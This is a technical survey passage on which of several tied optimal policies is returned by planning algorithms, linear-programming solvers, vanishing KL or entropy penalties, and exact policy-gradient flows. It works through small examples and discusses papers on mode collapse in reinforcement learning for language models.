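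Some training methods have nonlinear objectives. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular methods maximise the average over prompts of h(Z), where Z is the total probability of a correct answer and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, h(Z) is Z. For a method that trains only on the correct samples, it is close to log Z, and for GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of samples, it is close to the arcsine of √Z. All of these objectives depend only on Z, so they are constant on the optimal face.

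If the network is flexible enough to bring Z arbitrarily close to 1 on every prompt, none of these objectives requires it to randomise.

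## Which tied policy do planning algorithms and linear-programming solvers return?

If we know the rewards and the transition probabilities, we can compute an optimal policy without training. The standard exact methods all find the same highest expected reward, but they can return different policies when actions tie. In the two-state process with c = 0.5, every optimal policy stays in state 1, but staying and switching tie in state 2.

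### The simplex method

The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, starts at one vertex of the polytope and moves along edges to better vertices. In the linear program over occupancy measures, each vertex corresponds to a deterministic policy, and each move, called a pivot, changes the action in one state.

To choose a pivot, the method computes the current policy's values V^π and then the advantage of every unused action:

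r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V^π(s′) − V^π(s).

The advantage is the gain from taking action a once in state s and then following π. Linear-programming textbooks call it the reduced cost, sometimes with the opposite sign. Switching to an action with a positive advantage raises expected reward by that advantage times the new policy's mass on the action. If no advantage is positive, the policy is optimal and the method stops.

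| Policy | V^π(1) | V^π(2) | Advantage of the other action in state 1 | Advantage of the other action in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (switch, switch) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (switch, stay) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| (stay, switch) | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (stay, stay) | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

Suppose the method starts at (switch, switch), where either change would help. Dantzig's rule picks the change with the largest advantage, which is in state 1, and moves to (stay, switch). This raises expected reward by 0.75 · 1, from 0 to 0.75. The method stops there because changing state 2 now has advantage 0 and changing state 1 back would lower the reward. A rule that picks the last improving action on the list changes state 2 first. It passes through (switch, stay), which earns 0.375, and stops at (stay, stay). Both runs end with an expected reward of 0.75, but at opposite ends of the optimal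 edge.

The policy returned also depends on the starting vertex. In the three-answer example, if a run starts at "always the third answer", each of the other two answers has an advantage of 1, so the method needs a second rule to choose between them, such as taking the lower index. A run that starts at "always the second answer" stops at once and returns that policy. The reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) doesn't affect either run, because the simplex method can only start from a vertex and this policy isn't one.

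When every state has a positive starting probability, an advantage of exactly 0 for an action the final policy does not choose means that another optimal vertex is one pivot away. The solver could therefore report the tie with almost no extra computation, but it does not move to the other vertex because doing so would not increase the expected reward.

Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes real solver implementations as full of special tricks, one of which is to perturb the bounds or the objective slightly. If a solver adds a small random amount to each reward, the perturbed problem has a single optimal vertex with probability 1. In the three-answer example, that vertex is the policy that always gives the correct answer with the larger addition. It is still optimal when the solver restores the original rewards, so the random additions determine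 which tied policy the solver returns.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration also computes the advantages, but it changes the action in every state where some advantage is positive. From (switch, switch) it goes directly to (stay, stay). These policies are opposite corners of the quadrilateral of occupancy measures, so the step crosses the interior instead of following an edge. Changing the action in one state would be a simplex pivot, so policy iteration amounts to making several pivots at once.

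Simultaneous changes can't interfere with one another. The total gain is the sum of one term per changed state: the new action's advantage times the new policy's mass on that action. None of these terms is negative. Here the gain is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75.

There are several conventions for ties, and they give different results:

- If the method keeps the current action unless another is strictly better, a run that starts at (stay, switch) stays there, while one that starts at (switch, switch) ends at (stay, stay).
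- If it always takes the first action that attains the maximum, the result depends on the order of the list. The argmax function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, does this. With "stay" listed first, every run ends at (stay, stay).
- If it divides probability evenly among the tied actions, it returns a stochastic policy that stays in state 2 with probability 1/2.

Breaking ties at random can also keep the method running longer than necessary. Suppose it stops only when two successive policies are identical, and ten states have two best actions each. Even after the values have stopped changing, each new policy matches the last one with probability only 1/1,024. Stopping when the values no longer change avoids the problem.

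### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from any guess V₀ and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to get new ones. It stores no policy during these updates. After enough of them, it returns a policy that is greedy for the latest values.

Those values only approximate V*, and the error can break a tie. Starting from V₀ = (0, 0), the values after k updates are 2 − 2 · 2⁻ᵏ in state 1 and 1 − 2⁻ᵏ in state 2. The estimated value of staying in state 2 then exceeds that of switching by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, because k updates from zero count only the first k rewards. Staying brings a reward immediately, whereas switching brings larger rewards that begin one step later, so omitting later rewards lowers the estimate for switching more. Value iteration therefore returns (stay, stay) after any number of exact updates, whatever the order of the actions. In standard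 double precision, the gap rounds to zero after 54 updates, and from then on the choice depends on the order in which the actions are listed.

With V₀ = (10, 0), the updates give (6, 5), (4, 3), (3, 2) and so on, approaching (2, 1). The two actions in state 2 tie exactly after every update, so the tie-breaking rule determines which one is chosen there from the start.

None of this arises for a single prompt, because one update gives the rewards themselves. The method takes the argmax of (1, 1, 0) and, by the usual convention of picking the first maximum, returns "always the first answer". Listing the answers in a different order could make it return the other correct one.

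### The central path

Interior-point methods approach the optimum through the inside of the polytope. They add to the objective a logarithmic barrier, which falls to minus infinity as any entry approaches zero:

maximise Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a) + τ Σ log ν(s,a), subject to the flow equations.

For every τ > 0 this objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximiser. As τ falls, the maximisers trace a curve called the central path. According to *Long and winding central paths* (2014), this path is near the centre of the whole polytope for very large τ and converges to an optimal solution as τ goes to 0.

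In the three-answer example, we maximise π₁ + π₂ + τ(log π₁ + log π₂ + log π₃) with probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to the three probabilities must be equal:

1 + τ/π₁ = 1 + τ/π₂ = τ/π₃.

The first equation gives π₁ = π₂. Writing p for both, so that π₃ = 1 − 2p, turns the second into 2p² + (3τ − 1)p − τ = 0, and therefore

p = [1 − 3τ + √(1 + 2τ + 9τ²)] / 4.

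| τ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.268 | 0.732 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.082 | 0.918 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| limit as τ → 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The path runs straight from the centre of the triangle to the midpoint of the optimal edge. The reference policy doesn't appear in the barrier, so the extra probability it gives the first answer has no effect.

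On the central path, each pair's mass times its slack equals τ, whereas at an optimum complementary slackness requires this product to be 0. With n state-action pairs, the products sum to nτ, so the loss in expected reward is at most nτ. For the three answers at τ = 0.01, this bound is 0.03 and the actual loss is 0.01.

### The analytic centre

The path ends at the analytic centre of the optimal face. This is the point on the face that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the pairs' masses, counting only pairs that have positive mass somewhere on the face. On the edge (p, 1 − p, 0), the sum is log p + log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With m correct answers to one prompt, the analytic centre gives each probability 1/m, so each correct string for the colouring prompt gets 1/4.

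Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, call the convergence theorem well known and cite a 2005 textbook by Roos, Terlaky and Vial. *Interior point methods are not worse than Simplex* (2022) also states the theorem for the dual program, whose path ends at the analytic centre of its own optimal face.

A short argument proves it for occupancy measures. The loss is at most nτ, so the path can only approach points of the optimal face. Suppose it came arbitrarily close to a point x of the face other than the analytic centre c. We could then take a point on the path very near x and add c − x to it. This shift leaves expected reward unchanged, because x and c are both optimal. It also leaves the masses of the suboptimal pairs unchanged, because x and c are both zero there. On the remaining pairs, the shifted point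 is close to c, so its sum of logarithms is higher than the original point's. The shifted point therefore has a higher barrier objective, which contradicts the original point being the maximiser.

The analytic centre mixes all the tied actions, but it need not mix them evenly. For the two-state process, write y for ν(2,switch). On the optimal edge, the masses on the other two optimal pairs are 0.5 + y for staying in state 1 and 0.5 − 2y for staying in state 2. Setting the derivative of

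log(0.5 + y) + log(0.5 − 2y) + log y

to zero gives 6y² + y − 0.25 = 0, so y ≈ 0.137. The policy then stays in state 2 with probability 0.62. This is neither the even split of 0.5 nor the 0.67 at the midpoint of the edge, because the barrier also rewards mass on staying in state 1, and switching brings more runs there.

Dadush and colleagues point out in a footnote that the centre also depends on how we write the constraints, not just on the set of solutions. For example, adding the redundant inequality π₁ ≤ 1 to the three-answer program excludes no policy. But a solver that also puts a barrier on this inequality maximises log p + 2 log(1 − p) on the optimal edge, so the first answer's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

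Treating each token as an action can have a similar effect. Suppose that only 113, 131 and 313 were correct. With whole strings as actions, the analytic centre gives each a probability of 1/3. With one digit per action, the barrier also includes the masses on the first and second digits, and the probabilities become 5/16, 5/16 and 3/8. 313 gets more because no other correct string shares its first digit. The analytic centre is therefore fully mixed, but it is uniform only in symmetric cases.

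### Crossover

The simplex method ends at a vertex, whereas an interior-point method returns a point near the analytic centre. Most solvers then apply a further procedure, crossover, to reach a vertex. *From an Interior Point to a Corner Point* (2021) describes the traditional version as a series of simplex-like steps that push the solution towards a corner, and credits Megiddo (1991) with an algorithm that finds an optimal basis from optimal solutions to both programs. (A basis is a set of independent columns, one for each equation, that determines a vertex.)

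Crossover starts from an optimal point that isn't a vertex and moves in a direction that keeps the objective constant until an entry reaches zero. It repeats this until it arrives at a vertex. The proof that some vertex is always optimal uses the same steps.

From (0.5, 0.5, 0), the only such direction raises the probability of one correct answer and lowers the other's by the same amount. Moving one way leads to (1, 0, 0) and moving the other way leads to (0, 1, 0). Both are equally far away, so the choice depends on the implementation. The even mixture that the central path produced doesn't affect which one the solver returns.

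A simpler way to find a deterministic optimal policy in a decision process is to keep any one of the actions with positive mass in each state with positive mass, and drop the others. All the actions with positive mass are best actions, so the resulting policy is optimal.

*Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) gives three practical reasons for wanting a vertex. The simplex method can restart from it after a small change to the problem, most of its variables are at their bounds, and a list of the basis columns specifies it exactly. Users rarely turn crossover off, according to the same paper. Someone who solves for a policy with a solver's usual settings will therefore normally get a deterministic one, even if the solver starts with an interior-point method.

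Crossover can fail when its starting point is inaccurate. *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic* (2024) proves that its method reaches an optimal vertex with probability 1 from an exactly optimal solution. In tests on 100 problems, the method started from approximate solutions produced by a gradient-based solver. It found vertices that were optimal for both the primal and dual programs in 95 cases with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, but in only 76 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

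### The 2026 algorithm for linear programming

A linear-programming algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the data have. The numbers it stores must also stay reasonably short. *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* proves that policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule are strongly polynomial for decision processes with a fixed discount factor.

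On 20 October 2026, Dadush and colleagues still described it as an open question whether linear programs in general have a strongly polynomial algorithm. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one on 24 November. Since a finite discounted decision process is a linear program, the result also covers these processes, with the discount factor as part of the data. The result concerns how fast an optimum can be found and doesn't change the optimal face of a tied problem.

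On the same day OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that the number of edges needed to get from any vertex of a polytope to any other is bounded by a polynomial in the dimension and the number of sides. Huiberts explains that a simplex method that visits only exact vertices therefore can't run in polynomial time on every linear program. Occupancy polytopes are not counterexamples, because we can turn any deterministic policy into any other by changing one state's action at a time. Each change follows at most one edge, so the number of edges needed never exceeds the number of states.

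## Which tied policy does a vanishing entropy or KL penalty select?

Which tied policy a solver returns depends on details such as the order of the actions. A KL penalty removes this arbitrariness, because the penalised objective

R(π) − τ · D(π, π₀)

has a single optimum for every τ > 0. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty, and papers on language models usually call it β. Dymetman traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which Ziegler and colleagues brought to language models in 2019.

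For a single prompt with n possible answers, the entropy-bonus objective R(π) + τH(π) is a special case of the KL-penalised objective R(π) − τD(π, π₀). If π₀ makes all the answers equally likely, then D(π, π₀) = log n − H(π), so the two objectives differ only by the constant τ log n.

### The optimum for one prompt

We want the probabilities that maximise Σ π(a)r(a) − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) and sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to all the probabilities must equal the same constant λ, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help:

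r(a) − τ [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1] = λ.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / W, where W = Σ π₀(b) exp(r(b)/τ), summed over all answers b.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. If we call this policy π_τ, the objective at any policy π equals τ log W − τ D(π, π_τ), as *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) shows. Every other policy therefore falls short of the maximum by τ times its divergence from π_τ.

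With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^(1/τ) and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correct answers keep the proportions they had in π₀. In the three-answer example, where π₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first two answers stay in the ratio 5:3 at every τ.

| τ | Optimum with a KL penalty to π₀ | Optimum with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
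| 1 | (0.572, 0.343, 0.084) | (0.422, 0.422, 0.155) |
| 0.5 | (0.605, 0.363, 0.033) | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) |
| 0.1 | (0.625, 0.375, 0.00001) | (0.500, 0.500, 0.00002) |
| limit as τ → 0 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

With the KL penalty, the wrong answer keeps 3.3% of the probability at τ = 0.5 and about 0.001% at τ = 0.1.

The less often π₀ is right, the smaller τ must be. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/τ). If π₀ solves a prompt once in a million tries, the optimum solves it 2.2% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.05.

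At τ = 0, every policy on the optimal edge is optimal whatever π₀ is, but the limit of the optimal policy as τ goes to 0 depends on π₀. *Beyond the Last Loop* describes this limit both as the reference policy conditioned on being correct and as the reward-maximising policy closest to the reference. The two descriptions agree by Müller and Cayci's lemma about faces of the simplex. The point on a face with the smallest divergence from π₀ is π₀ with the answers outside the face removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Its divergence from π₀ is −log of the probability that π₀ gives to the face, which here is −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

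### Processes with several steps

In a decision process, Müller and Cayci's penalty is based on the sum over states of the KL divergence of π from π₀, weighted by ν(s), the share of time that π spends in state s. In this subsection and the next, D(π, π₀) stands for that sum. Müller and Cayci prove that if every state is reached, the penalised optimum converges, as τ goes to 0, to the optimal policy with the smallest D(π, π₀).

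The main step is short. Let π_τ be the penalised optimum and let π′ be any policy that maximises plain expected reward. The penalised objective is at least as high at π_τ as at π′, so

R(π_τ) − τD(π_τ, π₀) ≥ R* − τD(π′, π₀),

which rearranges to

0 ≤ R* − R(π_τ) ≤ τ [D(π′, π₀) − D(π_τ, π₀)].

The bracket can't be negative, so π_τ is never farther from π₀ than π′. The loss R* − R(π_τ) is at most τD(π′, π₀), which goes to 0 as τ does, so π_τ approaches the optimal face. Its limit is therefore an optimal policy at least as close to π₀ as any other optimal policy. Only one optimal policy can be closest, because the divergence is strictly convex in the occupancy measure.

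The closest policy need not divide probability evenly between tied actions, even when π₀ does. Suppose a run starts with a choice between L, which wins at once, and R, which leads to a second state where one action wins and three lose. A win earns 1, and there is no discounting. A policy can win every time after either first action, so L and R tie. Let π₀ choose uniformly in both states.

The limiting policy chooses L with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2. Without discounting, the divergences at each step add up to the divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete runs. We can therefore treat each run as one answer and condition π₀ on winning. Under π₀, half of all runs win through L and one eighth win through R, so L's share of the wins is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

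Working backwards from the end gives the same result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) contains the general formula, in which the penalised value of a partial answer is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/τ) over the reference policy's continuations. After L this value is 1. After R it is τ log(¼e^(1/τ) + ¾), or about 1 − τ log 4 when τ is small. The gap of τ log 4 shrinks to zero as τ does, but the tilting formula divides it by τ, so L is still four times as likely as R.

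An entropy bonus on the two choices would split the first choice half and half. Once the policy always picks the winning action in the second state, that choice has no entropy, and the first has the most entropy when it is even. The KL penalty differs between the first two actions because winning after R requires raising an action's probability from ¼ to 1, which adds a KL term of log 4.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model's tokens. If two first tokens can both lead to a correct answer, a vanishing KL penalty favours each in proportion to how often the reference model succeeds after it. Without discounting, the limit is the same whether we treat tokens or whole answers as actions, but the limit of the logarithmic barrier used in interior-point methods can depend on that choice.

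In the two-state process with c = 0.5, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty to the uniform policy are equivalent, because there are two actions at every step. Every optimal policy always stays in state 1. If it stays in state 2 with probability p, its visit-weighted divergence from the uniform policy is

log 2 − ν(2)H(p), where ν(2) = 0.25/(1 − p/2)

and H(p) is the entropy of the choice in state 2. The minimum is at p = 0.618. Staying is likelier than switching because it brings the run back to a state where the policy can randomise again, whereas in state 1 it can't randomise without losing reward.

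In a later theorem, Müller and Cayci instead describe the limit as the policy that is uniform over the optimal actions in each state. That is right for a single prompt, but in this process it would give p = 0.5, which has a larger divergence from the uniform policy than the correct limit does. Their theorem about the closest optimal policy gives the correct limit.

### How quickly the error shrinks

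The inequality above also bounds the loss in expected reward by τ times the smallest divergence of any optimal policy from π₀. Müller and Cayci note that this linear bound holds for penalties in general. In the three-answer example at τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.022 and the actual loss is 0.000011, about 2,000 times smaller.

They prove a much sharper result for the KL penalty. Apart from factors that grow or shrink like a power of 1/τ, the loss is e^(−Δ/τ), with matching upper and lower bounds. The same rate holds for the divergence of the limit from π_τ. (The proof uses the fact that the penalised optima trace the path of a natural policy gradient flow, with 1/τ as the time.)

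The exponent Δ is the smallest positive slack, which is the loss from the least bad suboptimal action. A suboptimal action with slack g has probability roughly π₀e^(−g/τ), so for small τ the action with the smallest slack accounts for most of the loss. With one prompt and a 0/1 reward, Δ is 1, and the loss in the example is close to 0.25e^(−1/τ).

A near-tie makes Δ small, so the fast decline begins only at a smaller τ. In the two-state process, Δ is 1.5 when c = 0.5. When c = 0.4, staying in state 2 has a slack of only 0.1, so the exponential factor is still 0.37 at τ = 0.1. The linear bound doesn't involve Δ, so it remains useful near a tie.

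According to Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, Cominetti and San Martín had proved exponential convergence for linear programs more than 20 years earlier, but only for sufficiently small τ and without usable constants. Weed gave a short proof with explicit constants for every linear program. The limit still depends on which entropy we reward. If we reward the entropy of the occupancy measure instead of the visit-weighted entropy of the choices, the probability of staying in state 2 tends to 0.70 rather than 0.618.

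Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes the rate. For one prompt, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimal probability of a correct answer under the penalty τD(π₀, π):

Z = [1 − τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τZ₀)] / 2,

where Z₀ is the probability under π₀. With Z₀ = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the wrong answer keeps 1.8%, compared with 0.001% under the usual penalty. The correct answers again keep their ratio of 5:3, so the limit is the same, but the loss shrinks only in proportion to τ.

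The swapped penalty is a logarithmic barrier, because −τD(π₀, π) equals τ Σ π₀(a) log π(a) plus a constant. For a wrong answer with a small probability p, the barrier's slope grows like τ/p, so it balances a reward gap of 1 when p is on the order of τ. The slope of the usual KL penalty grows only like τ log(1/p), so it doesn't balance the gap until p is about e^(−1/τ).

### Does the penalised objective itself cause collapse?

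Dividing the tilting formula for one answer by the formula for another removes W:

π_τ(a)/π_τ(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/τ).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) to argue that the optimum of the usual objective often has little variety. In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they write that the objective induces diversity collapse "by construction", whatever algorithm optimises it.

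*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a positive probability if π₀ does. But that probability can be too small for the answer ever to appear in a sample. Whether the objective causes collapse depends on why one answer is more likely than another at the optimum.

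Sometimes the reason is a near-tie in the rewards. If two answers are equally likely under π₀ and their rewards differ by 0.01, the better one is about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.001. With a gap of 0.1, as in an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³. Here the objective itself concentrates the policy. But plain expected reward already has a unique best answer, so the optimal face is a single vertex, and the policy collapses onto it because the penalty is too weak to prevent this. At the same τ, a gap of 0.0001 would give a ratio of only 1.1.

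When the better answer is less likely under π₀, τ determines which answer is more likely under the optimal policy. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under π₀. The formula predicts that they become equally likely at τ = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, the better answer became the more likely one between τ = 0.15 and τ = 0.10.

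Adding other reward terms to a 0/1 checker can create near-ties between correct answers, which the checker alone rewards equally. With a penalty of 0.0003 for each token of deviation from the requested length, like the one in Aggarwal and Welleck's method, and τ = 0.001, a correct answer that is ten tokens off becomes 20 times less likely relative to one of exactly the right length.

When two correct answers are exactly tied, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under π₀. The penalised objective therefore doesn't cause collapse within the face. In the three-answer example, the policy loses entropy only because the wrong answer's probability goes to zero.

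It doesn't correct a lopsided reference policy either. If π₀ were (0.792, 0.008, 0.2), the first answer would be 99 times as likely as the second, and the limit would be (0.99, 0.01, 0). GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because they call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. The limiting policy is nearly deterministic, but the imbalance was there before training, and the second answer's probability has risen from 0.8% to 1%. Their result that lowering τ never helps the rarer of two equally rewarded answers is correct if "help" means raising its share of the correct answers.

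Removing the imbalance requires changing the reward. Adding τ log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) to the reward of the rarer answer b makes the two answers equally likely. At τ = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0046 offsets the 99 to 1 ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues base a training method on this adjustment.

One of their experiments suggests that training can concentrate a policy more than the objective requires. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to write either 1 or 2 in a specified format, with a reward of 1 for either number. Under an ordinary KL penalty, across several strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that wrote only 1 could be near that optimum if the base model almost never wrote 2, but a run that wrote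 only 2 could not, because the optimal policy under equal rewards still prefers 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards collapse comes from expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. For exact ties, expected reward is constant on the optimal face, so the location of the optimum can't explain this pressure. Any pressure towards one correct answer must come from how training moves the policy.

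### Is the uniform-correct policy ever exactly optimal?

The uniform-correct policy gives every correct answer the same probability and every wrong answer probability 0. Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that it is the unique maximiser of expected reward plus τH(π) for every positive τ below some threshold. The tilting formula contradicts this. With m correct answers out of n, the optimum gives each wrong answer the probability

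1 / (m e^(1/τ) + n − m),

which is positive at every τ > 0. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* likewise proves that a KL penalty over the full policy keeps the optimal probability of a correct answer strictly below 1.

The error in Lochab and colleagues' appendix proof is in the first step. They take a policy with probability ε on wrong answers and move all of that probability to a correct one, which raises expected reward by ε. They then claim that entropy changes by at most a constant times ε, where the constant is no larger than the logarithm of the number of answers. If that were true, the gain in reward would outweigh any loss of entropy for small enough τ.

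But the slope of −p log p is infinite at p = 0, so a very small probability on a wrong answer adds far more entropy than this bound allows. In the three-answer example with τ = 0.1, suppose the policy starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Moving ε = 0.00001 from the first answer to the wrong one lowers expected reward by 0.00001. The claimed bound on the change in entropy is ε log 3, or 0.000011, but entropy rises by 0.000118. Multiplied by τ, this is a gain of 0.0000118, which is more than the loss, so the uniform-correct policy is not optimal at τ = 0.1. The theorem also fails for smaller τ, because any ε below e^(−1/τ) gives a similar improvement.

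The second step of the proof shows that the policy should be uniform within the correct set. Under an entropy bonus, this holds at every τ > 0, not only at the small values the theorem requires. As τ goes to 0, the wrong answers' total probability also goes to 0, so the optimal policy converges to the uniform-correct policy, though that policy isn't optimal at any positive τ.

The difference is negligible for three answers at τ = 0.1, but it grows with the number of wrong answers. For the colouring prompt, with 4 correct strings and 23 wrong ones, the optimum under an entropy bonus is wrong 44% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 0.03% of the time at τ = 0.1. Long answers have far more wrong alternatives. If only one possible string in 10¹⁰⁰ is correct, τ must be below about 0.004 for the optimum to be right at least half the time. With a KL penalty, the total probability that π₀ gives the wrong strings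 matters, but their number doesn't.

Lochab and colleagues warn that an entropy bonus over all outputs can put more probability on wrong answers. Their training objective avoids this by penalising unevenness only among the correct answers. No term in it rewards a wrong answer, so the uniform-correct policy is its exact optimum at every positive penalty strength.

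## Which tied policy does following the exact gradient select?

Gradient ascent improves a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction depends on how we measure the length of a step. If we use the KL divergence between policies, ascent ends at the same tied policy that a vanishing KL penalty selects. Ascent ends at a vertex if we instead measure steps in the logits of a softmax policy, and all the probability goes to the correct answer that was more likely at the start.

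Both results concern the exact gradient, which averages over all possible answers instead of a sample. They also describe training as a gradient flow, the continuous path a policy follows as the steps become infinitely small.

### Gradient flows and penalised optima

Let P be a polytope, c·x a linear objective and φ a smooth, strictly convex function on the interior of P. We can use φ to measure distance. The squared length of a small step v from x is v·∇²φ(x)v, where ∇²φ(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. The gradient flow in this geometry has a velocity ẋ that satisfies

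v · ∇²φ(x)ẋ = v · c for every direction v that lies within P.

Müller and Cayci prove that this flow passes through the optima of a penalised problem, one after another. The left-hand side is the rate of change of v·∇φ(x), and the right-hand side is constant. Integrating from time 0 to time t therefore gives

v · [∇φ(xₜ) − ∇φ(x₀)] = t (v · c).

Now take the penalised problem

maximise c·x − (1/t) D_φ(x, x₀), where D_φ(x, x₀) = φ(x) − φ(x₀) − ∇φ(x₀)·(x − x₀).

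D_φ is the Bregman divergence, the height of φ at x above its tangent plane at x₀. It is zero at x₀ and positive elsewhere. At an interior maximum, the derivative of the penalised objective is zero in every direction v within P:

v · c − (1/t) v · [∇φ(x) − ∇φ(x₀)] = 0.

This is the same equation as before. The penalised objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximiser, and the flow is at that maximiser at time t. Müller and Cayci call this the central path property. Training for time t without a penalty gives the same policy as solving the penalised problem with τ = 1/t.

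The argument for the limit is the same as for a vanishing KL penalty. The loss at time t is at most D_φ(x*, x₀)/t for any optimal x*, and the flow is never farther from x₀ than x* is, as measured by D_φ. The flow therefore converges to the point of the optimal face with the smallest divergence from x₀, called the φ-projection of x₀ onto the face. This last step requires φ to be continuous up to the boundary and the flow to stay in the interior for all time.

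### Three geometries

If φ is the negative entropy Σ π(a) log π(a), then D_φ is the KL divergence and the flow is the natural policy gradient. For one prompt, write J for the current expected reward. Each probability then changes at the rate

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − J).

This formula is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theory uses for the shares of competing types in a population. The probabilities of two correct answers grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio never changes. In the three-answer example, the flow starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and converges to (0.625, 0.375, 0). At t = 10, the policy is the optimum for a KL penalty with τ = 0.1.

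If φ is half the sum of squared probabilities, the geometry is Euclidean. We subtract the average reward of 2/3 from each reward to keep the total probability at 1, so the probabilities change at the constant rates (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). The third probability reaches zero at t = 0.3, when the policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The theorem about limits doesn't apply because the flow reaches the boundary in finite time, but this policy is still the point on the edge closest to the starting policy in Euclidean distance.

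Natural gradient divides the wrong answer's 0.2 between the two correct answers in the ratio 5:3, while Euclidean ascent gives each of them 0.1. The final policies differ much more when the start is lopsided. From (0.792, 0.008, 0.2), natural gradient ends at (0.99, 0.01, 0) and Euclidean ascent at (0.892, 0.108, 0).

The third geometry uses the logarithmic barrier, φ = −Σ log π(a). Its gradient flow from the centre of the triangle is the interior-point solver's central path, which ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The flow from π₀ ends at (0.651, 0.349, 0). The velocity of πᵢ is πᵢ²(rᵢ − λ), with the same λ for every answer. Since r₁ = r₂, 1/π₁ and 1/π₂ change at the same rate and their difference stays at 4/3. Only that endpoint on the optimal edge has this difference.

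### Natural gradient over several steps

In a decision process, the natural gradient changes each action's probability at the rate

dπ(a|s)/dt = π(a|s) × the advantage of a in s.

The formula doesn't contain ν(s), so the policy learns as fast in rarely visited states as in others with the same advantages. Müller and Cayci prove that, if every policy visits every state, the flow converges to the optimal policy with the smallest visit-weighted KL divergence from the initial policy.

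Actions that tie under an optimal policy can have different advantages under the policies that come before it in training. In the two-state process with c = 0.5, start from the policy that chooses both actions with equal probability. In state 2, staying then has an advantage 0.375 higher than switching, because the policy hasn't yet learned to stay in state 1. The gap shrinks to zero as it learns to do so. Added up over the whole flow, the gap is 0.48, which makes staying e^0.48 = 1.62 times as likely as switching. The final policy therefore stays in state 2 with probability 0.618, which matches the limit of a vanishing penalty.

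In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) proved an earlier, weaker result for an actor-critic method, which alternates between estimating the values of actions from experience and adjusting the policy. Their method starts from a uniform policy, and each adjustment adds a multiple of the estimated values to the logits, with no penalty or exploration bonus. When each state has its own logits, this is natural policy gradient with estimated values.

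Let π̄ be the optimal policy that chooses evenly among the best actions in every state. With high probability, the visit-weighted divergence D(π̄, π) stays below log k + 1/(1 − γ)² for every policy π in a training run of any chosen length, where k is the number of actions. The divergence would be infinite if π gave zero probability to a tied action that π̄ uses, so the bound rules this out.

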